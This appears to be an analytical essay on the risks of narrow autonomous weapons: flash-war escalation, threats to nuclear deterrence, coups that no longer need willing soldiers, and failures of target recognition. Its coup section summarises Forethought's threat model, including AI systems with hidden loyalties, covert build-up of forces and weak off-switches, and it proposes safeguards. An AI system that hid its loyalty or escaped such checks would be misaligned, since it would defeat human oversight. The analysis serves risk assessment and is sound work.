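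Speed is dangerous here only because the replies grow. With $k = 0.8$, the same thirty replies reduce the fighting to almost nothing, and faster replies end it sooner. The exchange also stops when the drones in the area run out of ammunition or battery power. Somebody then has to send more, so people lose control of the whole conflict only if they have also automated the reinforcements. But people may already have died in the first minute, and the two governments would be deciding what to do next under much more pressure.

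Stock markets offer a parallel to escalation between autonomous weapons. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. A five-second pause in trading on one exchange helped to stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. No authority above two hostile states could impose such a pause on their weapons, and the damage from missile strikes could not be reversed in the same way.

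CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear that armies could fight similar "flash wars". Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat too fast for people to control. CNAS (2021) warns that competition could push armies to hand control to machines even if they would rather not, and that people might then be unable to manage escalation or end the war.

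Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who made the cost estimate for swarms, writes in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that an army wants to know exactly what its weapons will do, but an enemy who can also predict this will exploit it. For instance, if a drone always attacks any radar that tracks it, an enemy could place a radar beside a hospital or provoke the drone into firing first. To prevent this, engineers give the weapon more freedom to improvise, which also makes it harder for its owner to predict. When both sides do this, neither can know in advance how their weapons will react to each other.

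Engineers can ease this conflict, though probably not remove it. A drone could choose its route and timing unpredictably while keeping to a fixed area, a fixed list of targets and a ban on firing first. The owner would then know the worst the drone could do. But an enemy who discovered these limits could exploit them too, for example by waiting just outside the area. The owner would also be tempted to loosen them during a war.

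A war game at RAND, an American research organisation, provides some evidence on escalation. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, concluded that machine decisions can cause unintended escalation. The summary of the report on the bookseller Bookbot's website attributes this to speed, to differences between machine and human understanding, and to people's lack of experience with such systems.

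The difference between how people and machines interpret actions could matter even if the machines were slow. According to the findings on DefenceTalk, deterrence has mostly depended on people trying to understand other people, but now it also involves machines. A captain may turn his ship around as a peaceful gesture, but a tracking program registers a new course and speed and keeps treating the ship as a target unless it has been programmed to recognize a retreat.

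A war game can show that escalation of this kind is plausible, but not how often it would happen. Its designers also have to guess what future weapons will do, and those guesses affect the result. Wong and colleagues recommended more games with other scenarios. One of the report's co-authors complained in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that exaggerated forecasts had too much influence on the debate about military AI.

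### Finding and hitting nuclear launchers

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks. Submarines and missile lorries provide that ability mainly because they are hard to find. If drones with good sensors and image recognition could find them, an enemy might hope to destroy them all before they were used. The threatened state might then decide to fire first.

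Leaders may strike first if they believe, even wrongly, that their own weapons or the enemy's are vulnerable, as Oliver Guest points out in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a RAND working group similarly worried that better sensors and faster analysis could convince states that their nuclear forces were at risk and lead them to take drastic steps.

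One such step would be to build weapons that are harder to stop. RAND gives the example of Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and hit the American coast after an American first strike. It has to navigate and avoid defences on its own because communication under water is difficult, but people would presumably have chosen the target before launch.

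A successful first strike would have to destroy nearly everything. Suppose a state has $n$ mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys each with probability $s$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - s^n$$

With $s = 0.95$, a state with ten launchers keeps at least one about 40 per cent of the time. A state with a hundred keeps at least one more than 99 per cent of the time, and keeps five on average. Small arsenals are much more likely to be wiped out. Guest cites work on a hypothetical American attack on North Korea's weapons by Lieber and Press, who thought other nuclear powers would be much harder to disarm.

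If all the drones run the same software, the formula probably understates the chance of destroying every launcher. A program that recognises one camouflaged lorry may well recognise all of them. But shared errors also make complete failure more likely than the formula implies. An attacker who had never tested the software on the enemy's real launchers would not know which outcome to expect.

Guest gives several other reasons for doubt. Missiles in silos do not rely on hiding. After finding the launchers, an attacker would still have to destroy them at nearly the same moment. The United States could supposedly track Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear strikes followed. But if states respond by relying more on silos, they may be more inclined to launch as soon as their sensors indicate an attack, which could be a false alarm.

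### The raid on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. Some of the aircraft the drones hit were of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed.

Pilots chose the targets, and software guided the drones only on their final approach, so the raid was not an attack by autonomous weapons. It does show that cheap drones can damage part of a nuclear force.

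Bombers are also the easiest part of a nuclear force to hit, because they are large, fragile and often parked in the open. Most of Russia's ability to retaliate lies in its missiles, which the raid did not hit. Software that chose its own targets would have added little against parked aircraft at known airfields, since Ukraine evidently had enough pilots. It would be more useful for finding missile lorries in a forest, where drones might have to search for hours without a link to their pilots.

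Russia responded with more conventional attacks on Ukraine and did not use nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence against the idea that any successful attack on nuclear forces leads to nuclear war. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the raid was the start of a nuclear first strike. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers during a crisis, Russian leaders would have had to ask whether their missiles were next, perhaps with only minutes to decide.

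### Conventional weakness and accidents

Autonomous weapons could also make nuclear war more likely even if they play no part in launching nuclear weapons. If one state's drones could quickly defeat another's army, the weaker state might rely more on nuclear threats. NATO relied on such threats in the Cold War, when its members thought they might lose a conventional war against the Soviet Union. Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons threaten the existing balance of power, because new software could cancel out much of what the major powers have spent decades building.

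It is hard to say whether cheap drones make nuclear war more likely, because the effect depends on who gains from them and whether the losing side has nuclear weapons. Drones have helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army, and a state that can defend itself with them has less need of nuclear weapons. But if drones helped a small state defeat a nuclear power, the nuclear power would be tempted to use its nuclear weapons as a last resort.

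The last route is an incident that escalates, and Guest describes two versions. In one, autonomous weapons from two countries react to each other, and the escalation reaches the nuclear level because armies have connected the weapons to the AI systems that help with nuclear decisions. In the other, a malfunctioning weapon does something horrible, such as killing many civilians, and people decide to respond with nuclear weapons.

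He is sceptical of both, because nuclear powers have fought each other with conventional weapons before, and these fights did not necessarily become nuclear. He also objects to the first version that armies want autonomous weapons largely for places where communication is poor, so news of a clash would take time to reach any nuclear system. That seems right for drones being jammed at the front, but less so for a missile-defence network, which needs fast, reliable links to work.

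### Guest's estimate

Guest roughly estimates that narrow AI makes nuclear war over the next thirty years about 30 per cent more likely than it would otherwise be, assuming that nobody develops transformative AI in that time. This is a relative increase, so a 10 per cent chance would become 13 per cent. The 10 per cent used in the table below is only an example.

| Route to nuclear war | Guest's share of the increase | Added risk, in percentage points |
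|---|---|---|
| Weaker second-strike capability | 45% | 1.35 |
| Launch decisions handed partly to software | 30% | 0.90 |
| Leaders with worse information | 20% | 0.60 |
| Conventionally armed autonomous weapons | 5% | 0.15 |

Guest attributes half of the added risk to bad launch decisions by software or by misinformed leaders, for example after a warning system reports missiles that aren't there. He thinks people may defer too much to such a system even if they formally keep the decision to launch. He considers a fully automated launch system much less plausible. Notes he had read from workshops with senior military and government figures suggested that those figures thought building one would be crazy. Even the Soviet "Dead Hand", the usual historical example, apparently left the decision to soldiers in a bunker.

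Guest's 5 per cent probably understates the role of autonomous weapons, because he counts drones that hunt for missile lorries under second-strike capability. Adding even a fifth of that category would raise their share from 5 to 14 per cent. He stresses that his numbers are subjective and do not come from a formal model, and he based them mostly on reading from early 2022. They mainly show that one informed person who takes the general danger seriously thinks clashes between conventional autonomous weapons are a small part of it.

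### Lives saved against lives risked

A small increase in nuclear risk could still matter more than the lives that autonomous weapons save. Aguirre sets out the trade-off. Suppose that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons saves $D$ lives over some period but raises the probability of a war that kills $N$ people by $q$. The change costs more lives than it saves, on average, if

$$qN > D$$

A figure for $D$ comes from the commenter, probably Kyle Bogosian, who doubted that swarms could find enough victims. He wrote that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. If the larger war would kill a billion people, the low end of Aguirre's range for a large nuclear war, $q$ only has to exceed 650,000 divided by a billion, or 0.065 percentage points, to cancel out the lives saved.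 An increase in the risk of that war from 5 per cent to 5.07 per cent over the thirty years would be enough.

The threshold changes with the assumptions, but it stays low. It would be 0.65 percentage points for a war that killed 100 million people and 0.013 for one that killed five billion. The assumed saving of a quarter also looks high. Piloted drones already keep many soldiers away from the front, so only the additional lives saved by autonomy should count, and autonomous weapons will themselves kill people.

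Guest's numbers fall close to the threshold of 0.065 percentage points. He attributes 5 per cent of a 30 per cent increase to conventionally armed autonomous weapons, a relative increase of 1.5 per cent. That would exceed the threshold if the underlying risk over thirty years is above about 4.3 per cent. Aguirre cites estimates from 0.5 to 20 per cent for a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, so the increase could be above or below the threshold. Guest's figures also cover nuclear wars of any size, and many of those would kill far fewer than a billion people.

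Observation cannot settle the value of $q$. Distinguishing a risk of 5 per cent from one of 5.065 per cent by counting wars would take hundreds of thousands of separate thirty-year histories. Nobody has seen a war between two large autonomous forces, or a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. Any estimate therefore comes from judgements about the routes to war, which rest on a few games, some surveys and a handful of incidents involving piloted drones.

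Even the sign of $q$ is uncertain. In his comments under Aguirre's post, the sceptic argued that states go to war over national interests and that more precise weapons do little to change that. He thought a lower threshold for conflict need not mean more harm overall, since an incident that kills fewer people is less likely to escalate. He also asked how autonomous weapons could make escalation more likely while their users saw them as safe. If he is right about escalation, $q$ could be negative, and autonomous weapons would save lives on both sides of the calculation.

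Aguirre replied that autonomous weapons are harder to trace and less risky to use, and he pointed to American drone strikes as evidence that lower risk leads to more violence. He agreed that people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology, but concluded from this that states should be cautious. The contradiction the sceptic raised is only apparent, because a government can think a drone attack is safe when it risks no soldiers, and be wrong about how the other side will respond.

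The sceptic accepted that Aguirre's figure of a 10 per cent relative increase in nuclear risk would outweigh the lives saved, but considered it too pessimistic. Yet he suggested averages of a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and four billion deaths if it happened. With those figures, a relative increase of less than 0.2 per cent would offset the 650,000 lives saved. To defend autonomous weapons on the grounds that they save lives, he needs to show that they reduce nuclear risk or leave it almost unchanged, which is much harder than showing that Aguirre's 10 per cent is too high.

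The balance also differs from one weapon to another. A gun that protects a ship from missiles can save a crew of hundreds without threatening anyone's nuclear forces. A fleet of drones that searches enemy territory for lorries carrying missiles might save very few soldiers, while giving a nuclear-armed enemy a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

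## What is lost when force no longer needs willing soldiers?

A government that wants to kill or subdue a great many people has usually needed others to do it, and some of them have refused. Autonomous weapons could cut the number it needs. Sexton and Carneal, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, warn that an unscrupulous military could use such weapons to automate mass killing and get around its troops' consciences. The argument runs as follows:

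1. Large-scale violence has needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of them refuse, delay, leak the plan or desert, which makes the violence harder to carry out.
3. Weapons that need few operators remove most of these people.
4. A small group can therefore stage a coup, crush protests or commit a massacre more easily.

In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth says that rulers rely completely on other people's cooperation and obedience. The idea predates drones and comes from Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action.

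In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre writes that a weapon able to disobey its user might become impossible to control, but one that can't disobey removes a barrier to atrocities. Narrow systems remove that barrier because they don't understand what an order is for and refuse only what their designers have blocked.

### Soldiers who refused

On 18 May 1989, with students occupying Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian received an order to bring 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing. The transcript of his court martial, in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), records his objections. He wanted a political solution, and thought the police should be enough if the government had to use force. He also asked how anyone could carry out the task when good and bad people were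 mixed together in the crowd. He refused to lead the troops himself, but he passed the order on by telephone.

Xu later told a historian, "I'd rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history." Jacobs and Buckley (2014) report in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* that he spent four years in prison. But Torigian (2026) writes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that fellow officers persuaded him to drop his refusal the next day. By then the leadership had already decided to replace him, and his army set out for Beijing without him.

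Ordinary residents did more to delay the troops. They blocked the roads. One soldier recalled that students brought food to his stranded convoy and argued with the men for three days. Commanders worried that the soldiers might waver and pulled them back. The army returned on the night of 3 June and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,000. Even then, one division commander kept his men in the suburbs by pretending that his radio had failed.

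The leadership could do without Xu because it had mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops. If half of them had refused, at least 90,000 would have remained. His refusal still put a burden on the leaders, since it was one reason they called up so many. The crowds also delayed the soldiers for two weeks by talking to them, which would not work on a drone.

In two other cases, nobody found replacements. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany while armed police stood by, and nobody opened fire. It is hard to say how much this was due to unwilling men and how much to leaders who never gave a clear order. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow sent tanks into the city, but the special forces who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament never did. The coup collapsed within three days.

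Leaks work differently from refusals. A refusal matters only if too few willing people remain, whereas one leak can expose the whole plan. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot of $n$ people then stays secret with probability

$$0.99^n$$

If each participant in a plot independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is about 90 per cent with ten people and less than 1 per cent with 500. Weapons that reduce the number of participants would therefore help secret plotters considerably, but a government that kills openly has less to fear from leaks.

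### What happens when an army will not shoot

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examines 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded that a dictator step down, the police failed to contain them, and the dictator needed the army. The counts below come from its case list.

| What the army did | Crises | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
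|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Stayed out or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case unrated) |

Armies failed to defend the ruler in just over half of these crises. Their refusal seems to make only a moderate difference to whether the ruler falls, since most rulers fell even after a crackdown. The difference in whether democracy followed is much larger. It was in place five years later in 80 per cent of the cases where the army held back, against 26 per cent of those where it attacked.

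These figures don't prove that the army's choice caused the outcome. Generals may abandon a ruler because they can see he is about to lose power. Four of the fifteen cases of restraint were in communist Europe in 1989 and 1990, when the Soviet Union had stopped supporting its allies, and democracy might have come to some of those countries anyway.

The study also measures decisions by military institutions, which Croissant and colleagues distinguish from desertions by individual soldiers. Self-interest explains many of these decisions. According to GIGA's *The Dictator's Endgame*, a summary of the wider research project, armies are more likely to attack protesters under military regimes or under civilian dictators who have filled the top ranks with loyalists from particular ethnic groups. Armies that have not committed gross abuses have less to fear from a new government and are more willing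 to let the old one fall.

This weakens the argument about autonomous weapons, because they replace the person who shoots, not the general who decides whether to defend the ruler. A general with 10,000 drones can still change sides, but he no longer has to wonder whether his troops will obey. That doubt has presumably kept some generals from changing sides.

Protesters would also lose one of their best tactics, which is winning over the soldiers sent to stop them. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2008) argues from data on campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that peaceful movements are more likely than armed ones to win over the other side's supporters and security forces. Peaceful behaviour gives a soldier a reason to hold his fire, but a drone would attack anyone who matched its target profile. Protesters might still win over the people who run the drones, but would probably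 never meet them.

### When killers are easy to find

Rwanda is the hardest case for the argument. In 1994 the organisers of the genocide needed a very large number of killers and found them. Soldiers and militias took part, and so did many ordinary people, often with machetes and clubs. Some Rwandans refused or hid their neighbours at great risk, but the massacre never stopped for lack of killers.

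A shortage of willing people can't be relied on to prevent mass killing. Where a regime has plenty of supporters ready to kill, autonomous weapons would remove only a weak check. They could matter more in a country where most people would be horrified by an order to kill. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of country one is in, because propaganda, fear and pressure from neighbours can lead people to kill when they would once have refused.

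Soldiers also kill without orders. Jacobs and Buckley quote a man who rode with Xu's old army on the night of the massacre. Civilians threw bricks and attacked the vehicles with iron bars, and the soldiers, shaking with fear and rage, fired into the air and then into the crowd. "No one said to shoot," he said. Elsewhere, the confusion began with the leaders, who, according to the scholar Wu Renhua, had approved live fire that evening but passed the order down by word of mouth without making clear whether to aim at people.

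A machine doesn't get angry or avenge a dead friend, and it can record what it saw, what it attacked and who had set its limits. These are real advantages for a government that wants restraint, provided that the machine hits the right things. The lack of anger makes little difference if a government wants a massacre, and the machine's lack of pity may help such a government. Replacing soldiers removes both a restraint on bad orders and a source of unordered killing. Nobody seems to have data on whether soldiers' restraint has saved more lives than the killings they committed without orders have taken.

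Military disobedience doesn't always lead to more freedom. In four of the six coups that Croissant and colleagues studied, the officers replaced one dictator with another. An obedient machine army might protect a ruler from such officers as well as from his people. Aguirre thinks autonomous weapons could increase states' ability to use violence against their own citizens, but is unsure whether this would make those states more or less stable.

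### Military robots and coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, develops the argument in most detail. It notes that soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders has long restrained leaders. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If robots replaced the soldiers, one person might be able to stage a coup without any human support.

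Most of this concerns AI far more capable than a narrow weapon. Forethought assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can do everything a soldier does. It says the risks depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025. Its four routes to a coup with military AI look quite different if the weapon can only find and attack targets.

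| Route to a coup | With the advanced AI Forethought has in mind | With narrow autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Robot soldiers obey one leader even when his orders are illegal | Much the same: drones attack whatever an authorised user enters |
| Secret loyalty | AI systems hide whom they serve and build the same loyalty into their successors | A programmer or supplier hides a way to take control |
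| Hacking | A few people with superhuman hacking ability seize many systems at once | Possible if many drones share a flaw, but it takes skilled people |
| Secret build-up | AI and robots design and build an army without human workers | Not available: people still have to run the factories |

Of the risks posed by generally intelligent weapons, the one that applies most directly to narrow weapons is that a commander could use force without willing soldiers. This doesn't require sophisticated software. A generally intelligent robot soldier might at least be trained to obey the law, but a drone that only matches shapes can't recognise a coup and so has no basis for refusing to take part.

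Coups also seem never to have needed very many people. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions, perhaps a couple of thousand soldiers, have sufficed when they could keep other forces from intervening. Those soldiers often did little shooting. Narrow weapons could lower the number further, but an explosive drone that can kill a minister can't arrest one or run a ministry. Plotters have to do both, as well as hold buildings and persuade the rest of the army that the outcome is settled.

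### Who would run the drones?

Forethought observes that building a significant military force today takes many people a long time, which makes it almost impossible to do in secret. This obstacle protects a country better against private plotters, including terrorists, than against a president or general who already has a drone force.

Even a force of autonomous drones needs people to charge, arm, move and launch them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government wants to send 5,000 small drones against crowds in its capital within five hours. If a crew of two can launch 20 drones an hour, launching them all takes 50 crews, or 100 people.

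If each half-hour flight needed a pilot, the attacks would also take 500 pilots, all of whom would see the people they were about to kill. If software did the flying and searching, nine people could approve every attack, spending 30 seconds on each as before.

Most of the check therefore disappears before the weapon becomes strictly autonomous. A ruler who can't find 500 willing pilots can very probably find nine willing people in his own bodyguard. Human approval of each strike may have other merits, but it offers little protection against a leader who picks the approvers.

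The 100 people in the launch crews could still refuse. But unlike a soldier who aims at a crowd, they may not know what they are taking part in. A mechanic who charges batteries has no reason to know that the target profile describes protesters. By the time he finds out, the attack, or even a coup, may be over.

A longer campaign of repression gives the people who maintain and supply the weapons more time to find out how they are being used. Mechanics can then stay at home, drivers can deliberately lose deliveries, and foreign suppliers can stop sending chips. Replacing 5,000 expendable drones every week would require a factory and its workers. Narrow weapons therefore threaten to weaken the check that soldiers provide by refusing orders, most during a sudden massacre and least during years of dictatorship, when a regime also needs police, informers and prison guards.

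### Safeguards

Forethought proposes several ways to keep one person from controlling too much automated force. Armies could put each small group of weapons under a different officer, so that a commander who wanted to use thousands of them would need many subordinates to cooperate. Or they could require several senior people to approve any order to a large group, and perhaps let a court veto it.

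Suppose an order needs approval from three of five officials, and a plotter has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each one. If the five decide independently, he has only about a 6 per cent chance of getting enough approvals. But a ruler who appoints all five can choose people who will all approve, as dictators already do when they fill an officer corps with loyalists. The officials need separate employers, and preferably some of them should be people the ruler can't dismiss.

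The other proposals have limits of their own, some of them specific to narrow weapons:

- **Logs.** Records of who ordered what can deter an officer who expects a trial one day. They do less against someone who expects to win and then control the courts and the records, unless an outside body receives a copy as events happen.
- **Off-switches.** Forethought wants a remote switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI behaving well. Armies want autonomy largely because radio links fail, and a drone that can't hear its operator can't hear the switch either. A built-in time limit would work without a link, but somebody has to set it.
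- **Several suppliers.** If no company provides most of the weapons, a hidden way into one company's drones is not enough for a coup. This fails if the companies share components or software, and it does nothing about a president who commands them all lawfully.
- **A ban on firing at citizens.** Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons never attack a country's own people. A narrow system can't check citizenship, so the practical version is a lock that stops the drone from arming inside the country's borders. Ukraine could not accept such a lock, because it is fighting an invader at home.

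A leader with enough power could remove many of these safeguards, as Forethought admits, and a war would give him an excuse. But Forethought argues that some of them, such as terms in a supplier's contract, are hard for one side to change alone. It also thinks many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so even removable safeguards might prevent some attempts. That is plausible for an ambitious general but less so for a ruler who expects to lose office and go to prison.

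### How strong is the case?

Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers who could refuse to kill. This is a better candidate for a new kind of risk than the scale of killing, because states could already kill as many people without these weapons, and a large attack is still beyond most private groups. Every earlier weapon that could pick out its victims at close range, from the machete to the piloted drone, needed someone willing to use it on each of them. Mines and bombs can kill without a person choosing each victim, but they can't follow a crowd down a street and leave the shops standing.

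It is probably the strongest case of the three, though it rests more on reasoning than on evidence. No government is publicly known to have turned self-targeting drones on its own protesters or used them in a coup. Historically, soldiers' refusal has sometimes changed what happened to a country, but it can also fail completely, as in Rwanda.

The danger seems greatest where a leader controls the drones but doubts his army. Torigian thinks Xi Jinping most fears that the military will hesitate in an emergency, and other rulers who depend on troops to stay in power have the same reason to want weapons that fire when ordered. But a rival who got the control codes could use the drones too, which gives these rulers a reason to be wary of them.

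## Can a narrow system tell a lawful target from an unlawful one?

Replacing frightened or vengeful soldiers with machines protects civilians only if the machines can judge which attacks are lawful. This involves three tasks. The easiest is to recognise an object, such as a tank or a radar. It is harder to tell whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, and whether he is wounded or surrendering. The hardest is to weigh the civilian harm an attack would probably cause against the military gain.

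| Task | What sensors can measure | What depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Shape, heat, speed, sound, radar reflection, radio signals | Who is using it now, and whether it still works |
| Recognising a person's status | Clothing, a weapon, posture, movement | What the person is doing there, and why |
| Weighing harm against gain | People in view, distance to buildings, size of the blast | What the army's plan needs, who is indoors, how much harm is too much |

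### Objects

Narrow software is best at identifying targets that resemble nothing else nearby. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, lists submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radars as comparatively easy to identify, and notes that every ship has its own acoustic profile. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of these weapons, argues that when two uniformed armies are destroying each other's equipment, telling lawful from unlawful targets mostly means recognising objects. An anti-tank weapon might still mistake a heavy construction vehicle for a tank. On this view, that risk may make it unlawful to use the weapon near a building site, but it doesn't make the weapon itself unlawful.

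A system can also label an object correctly without establishing that it is a lawful target. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures and soldiers confirmed it. That was a success for an exercise, but in a real war a scrapped tank might be a monument in a village.

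### People

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A soldier is out of the fight if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself, or if the enemy holds him. He loses the protection if he attacks someone or tries to escape.

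Sparrow suggests that a machine might find enemy troops by looking for every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But this rule only detects people near guns. It would pick out a soldier, but also a hunter, a policeman or a medic beside an armed comrade, and it would miss a soldier who had put down his rifle to fly a drone.

The problem is worse where fighters wear no uniform. Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, gave people risk scores based partly on their phone calls, their social media connections and how often they moved house, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). None of these is an act of fighting, and someone who moves often may be a commander in hiding or a refugee.

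Researchers disagree about whether a narrow system can recognise surrender. Sparrow thinks it is much harder to tell that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up than to find them. The signals also vary with the situation, so he thinks a machine would have to interpret intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law only requires a clear signal, and that some autonomous platforms can already recognise patterns such as raised hands. Reliable recognition seems plausible when a soldier is standing in the open, but less so when he waves a shirt from a trench for two seconds.

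An explosive drone also can't take prisoners. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into the attempt, its processing and its completion. A drone that recognises the attempt can at most fly away. Sparrow thinks much depends on how long the weapon operates between launch and impact. People have time to surrender to a weapon that searches for targets for hours, but one that hits within seconds resembles an artillery shell, which nobody expects to recognise a surrender.

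The rule on wounded soldiers raises a different problem. The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot high above a trench is not expected to know what an infantryman inside it can see. A small drone may be two metres from a man who has lost a leg, with nobody watching its video. If only the commander's knowledge counts, an army could escape the duty to spare him by not watching. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* itself accepts that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacity or limit the weapon to attacking people who are clearly able to fight. Few weapons that target people could meet that condition.

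### How recognition fails

Software often fails because a battlefield differs from the pictures engineers trained it on. Researchers have long tested recognition on a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and networks now get about 99 per cent right. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises vehicles, because it could be recognising the ground around them.

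Shaya then used a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models, taken in five settings. A network trained in two simple settings got 96.8 per cent right on new images from those settings, but only 22.8 per cent in three cluttered ones. Hiding the background raised the score to 30.8 per cent, which means the background had caused some of the errors. Changing the radar's viewing angle also lowered accuracy. With the same amount of training data, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away.

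These figures don't measure how often a weapon would strike the wrong target, because the network had to choose among 40 models, and a weapon that confuses two kinds of civilian lorry does no harm if it attacks neither. Another of Shaya's results is more worrying. When the training images showed most models from the test angle but a few only from 45 degrees away, the network recognised 9 per cent of the test images of those few and usually mistook them for the other models. In the same way, a weapon trained on many pictures of tanks from above but few of tractors from above might tend to mistake tractors for tanks.

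Field tests can hide such problems. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that engineers who test a weapon only in temperate Europe may keep adjusting it until it works there, and make it worse in the tropics without noticing. Large training sets can also be less varied than they sound. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, uses software trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is about four to nine hours of video, though the engineers probably chose the frames with care.

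Labels are another source of error. If an analyst labels tractors as missile launchers in the training pictures, the software learns the mistake, and a test that uses the same analyst's labels counts it as a success. Labels for people may be guesses, since a photograph rarely shows who is a fighter. Labels also go out of date. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) points out that accuracy can fall during a war when armies change their uniforms.

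The enemy will also try to fool the software. A wooden dummy tank usually only wastes a drone. Disguising launchers as farm lorries is more dangerous for civilians, because the other side may add farm lorries to its target profile. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but soldiers who learn that raised hands stop a drone have a reason to fake surrender. Human soldiers can be tricked this way too, but a trick that fools shared software keeps working until engineers change the software, and a hasty change could endanger people who really are surrendering.

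Raising the confidence threshold may not prevent these errors, because the confidence score can be wrong too. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in December 2021 on an experimental American program. Engineers had trained it on pictures of a single missile taken at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but Major General Daniel Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The score measures how well a picture fits the patterns the software has learned. It matches the real chance of being right only if the new pictures resemble the training pictures, and the software may give no warning when they don't.

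### What newer models have changed

Recognition has improved a lot since 2015, when Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not let moving machines recognise objects reliably in varied surroundings. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models, trained on captioned pictures from the internet, on 18 types of military vehicle. The older models got 31 to 35 per cent right, while the best newer one got 88.5 per cent with no special training on the vehicles.

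Those results were for clear pictures. The researchers also covered parts of the pictures with artificial obstacles. With about 80 per cent of the picture hidden, accuracy for one of the newer models fell by 22 percentage points when the obstacles were broad bars and by 60 points when they were streaks of simulated rain.

They also gave an earlier model a little extra training on the vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88 per cent. But averaged across all levels of simulated snow, the model then kept only 36 per cent of its clear-weather accuracy, down from 54 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of 30 per cent before the training and 32 per cent after it. An army that tested the model only in clear weather would have seen a big improvement, nearly all of which would disappear in snow.

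In a small test on real footage from Ukraine, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos and had one of the newer models sort them into broad types, such as trucks and self-propelled guns. It got 81 and 88 per cent right in two of the videos but 45 per cent in the other, apparently because of differences in video quality. Better models have therefore largely solved the problem of classifying vehicles in clear pictures, but have helped less with poor ones.

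How accurate a system is compared with people matters more than its accuracy alone. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. Newer software might well close that gap, but no army seems to have published an updated comparison.

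### Why the same machine is safe in one place and not in another

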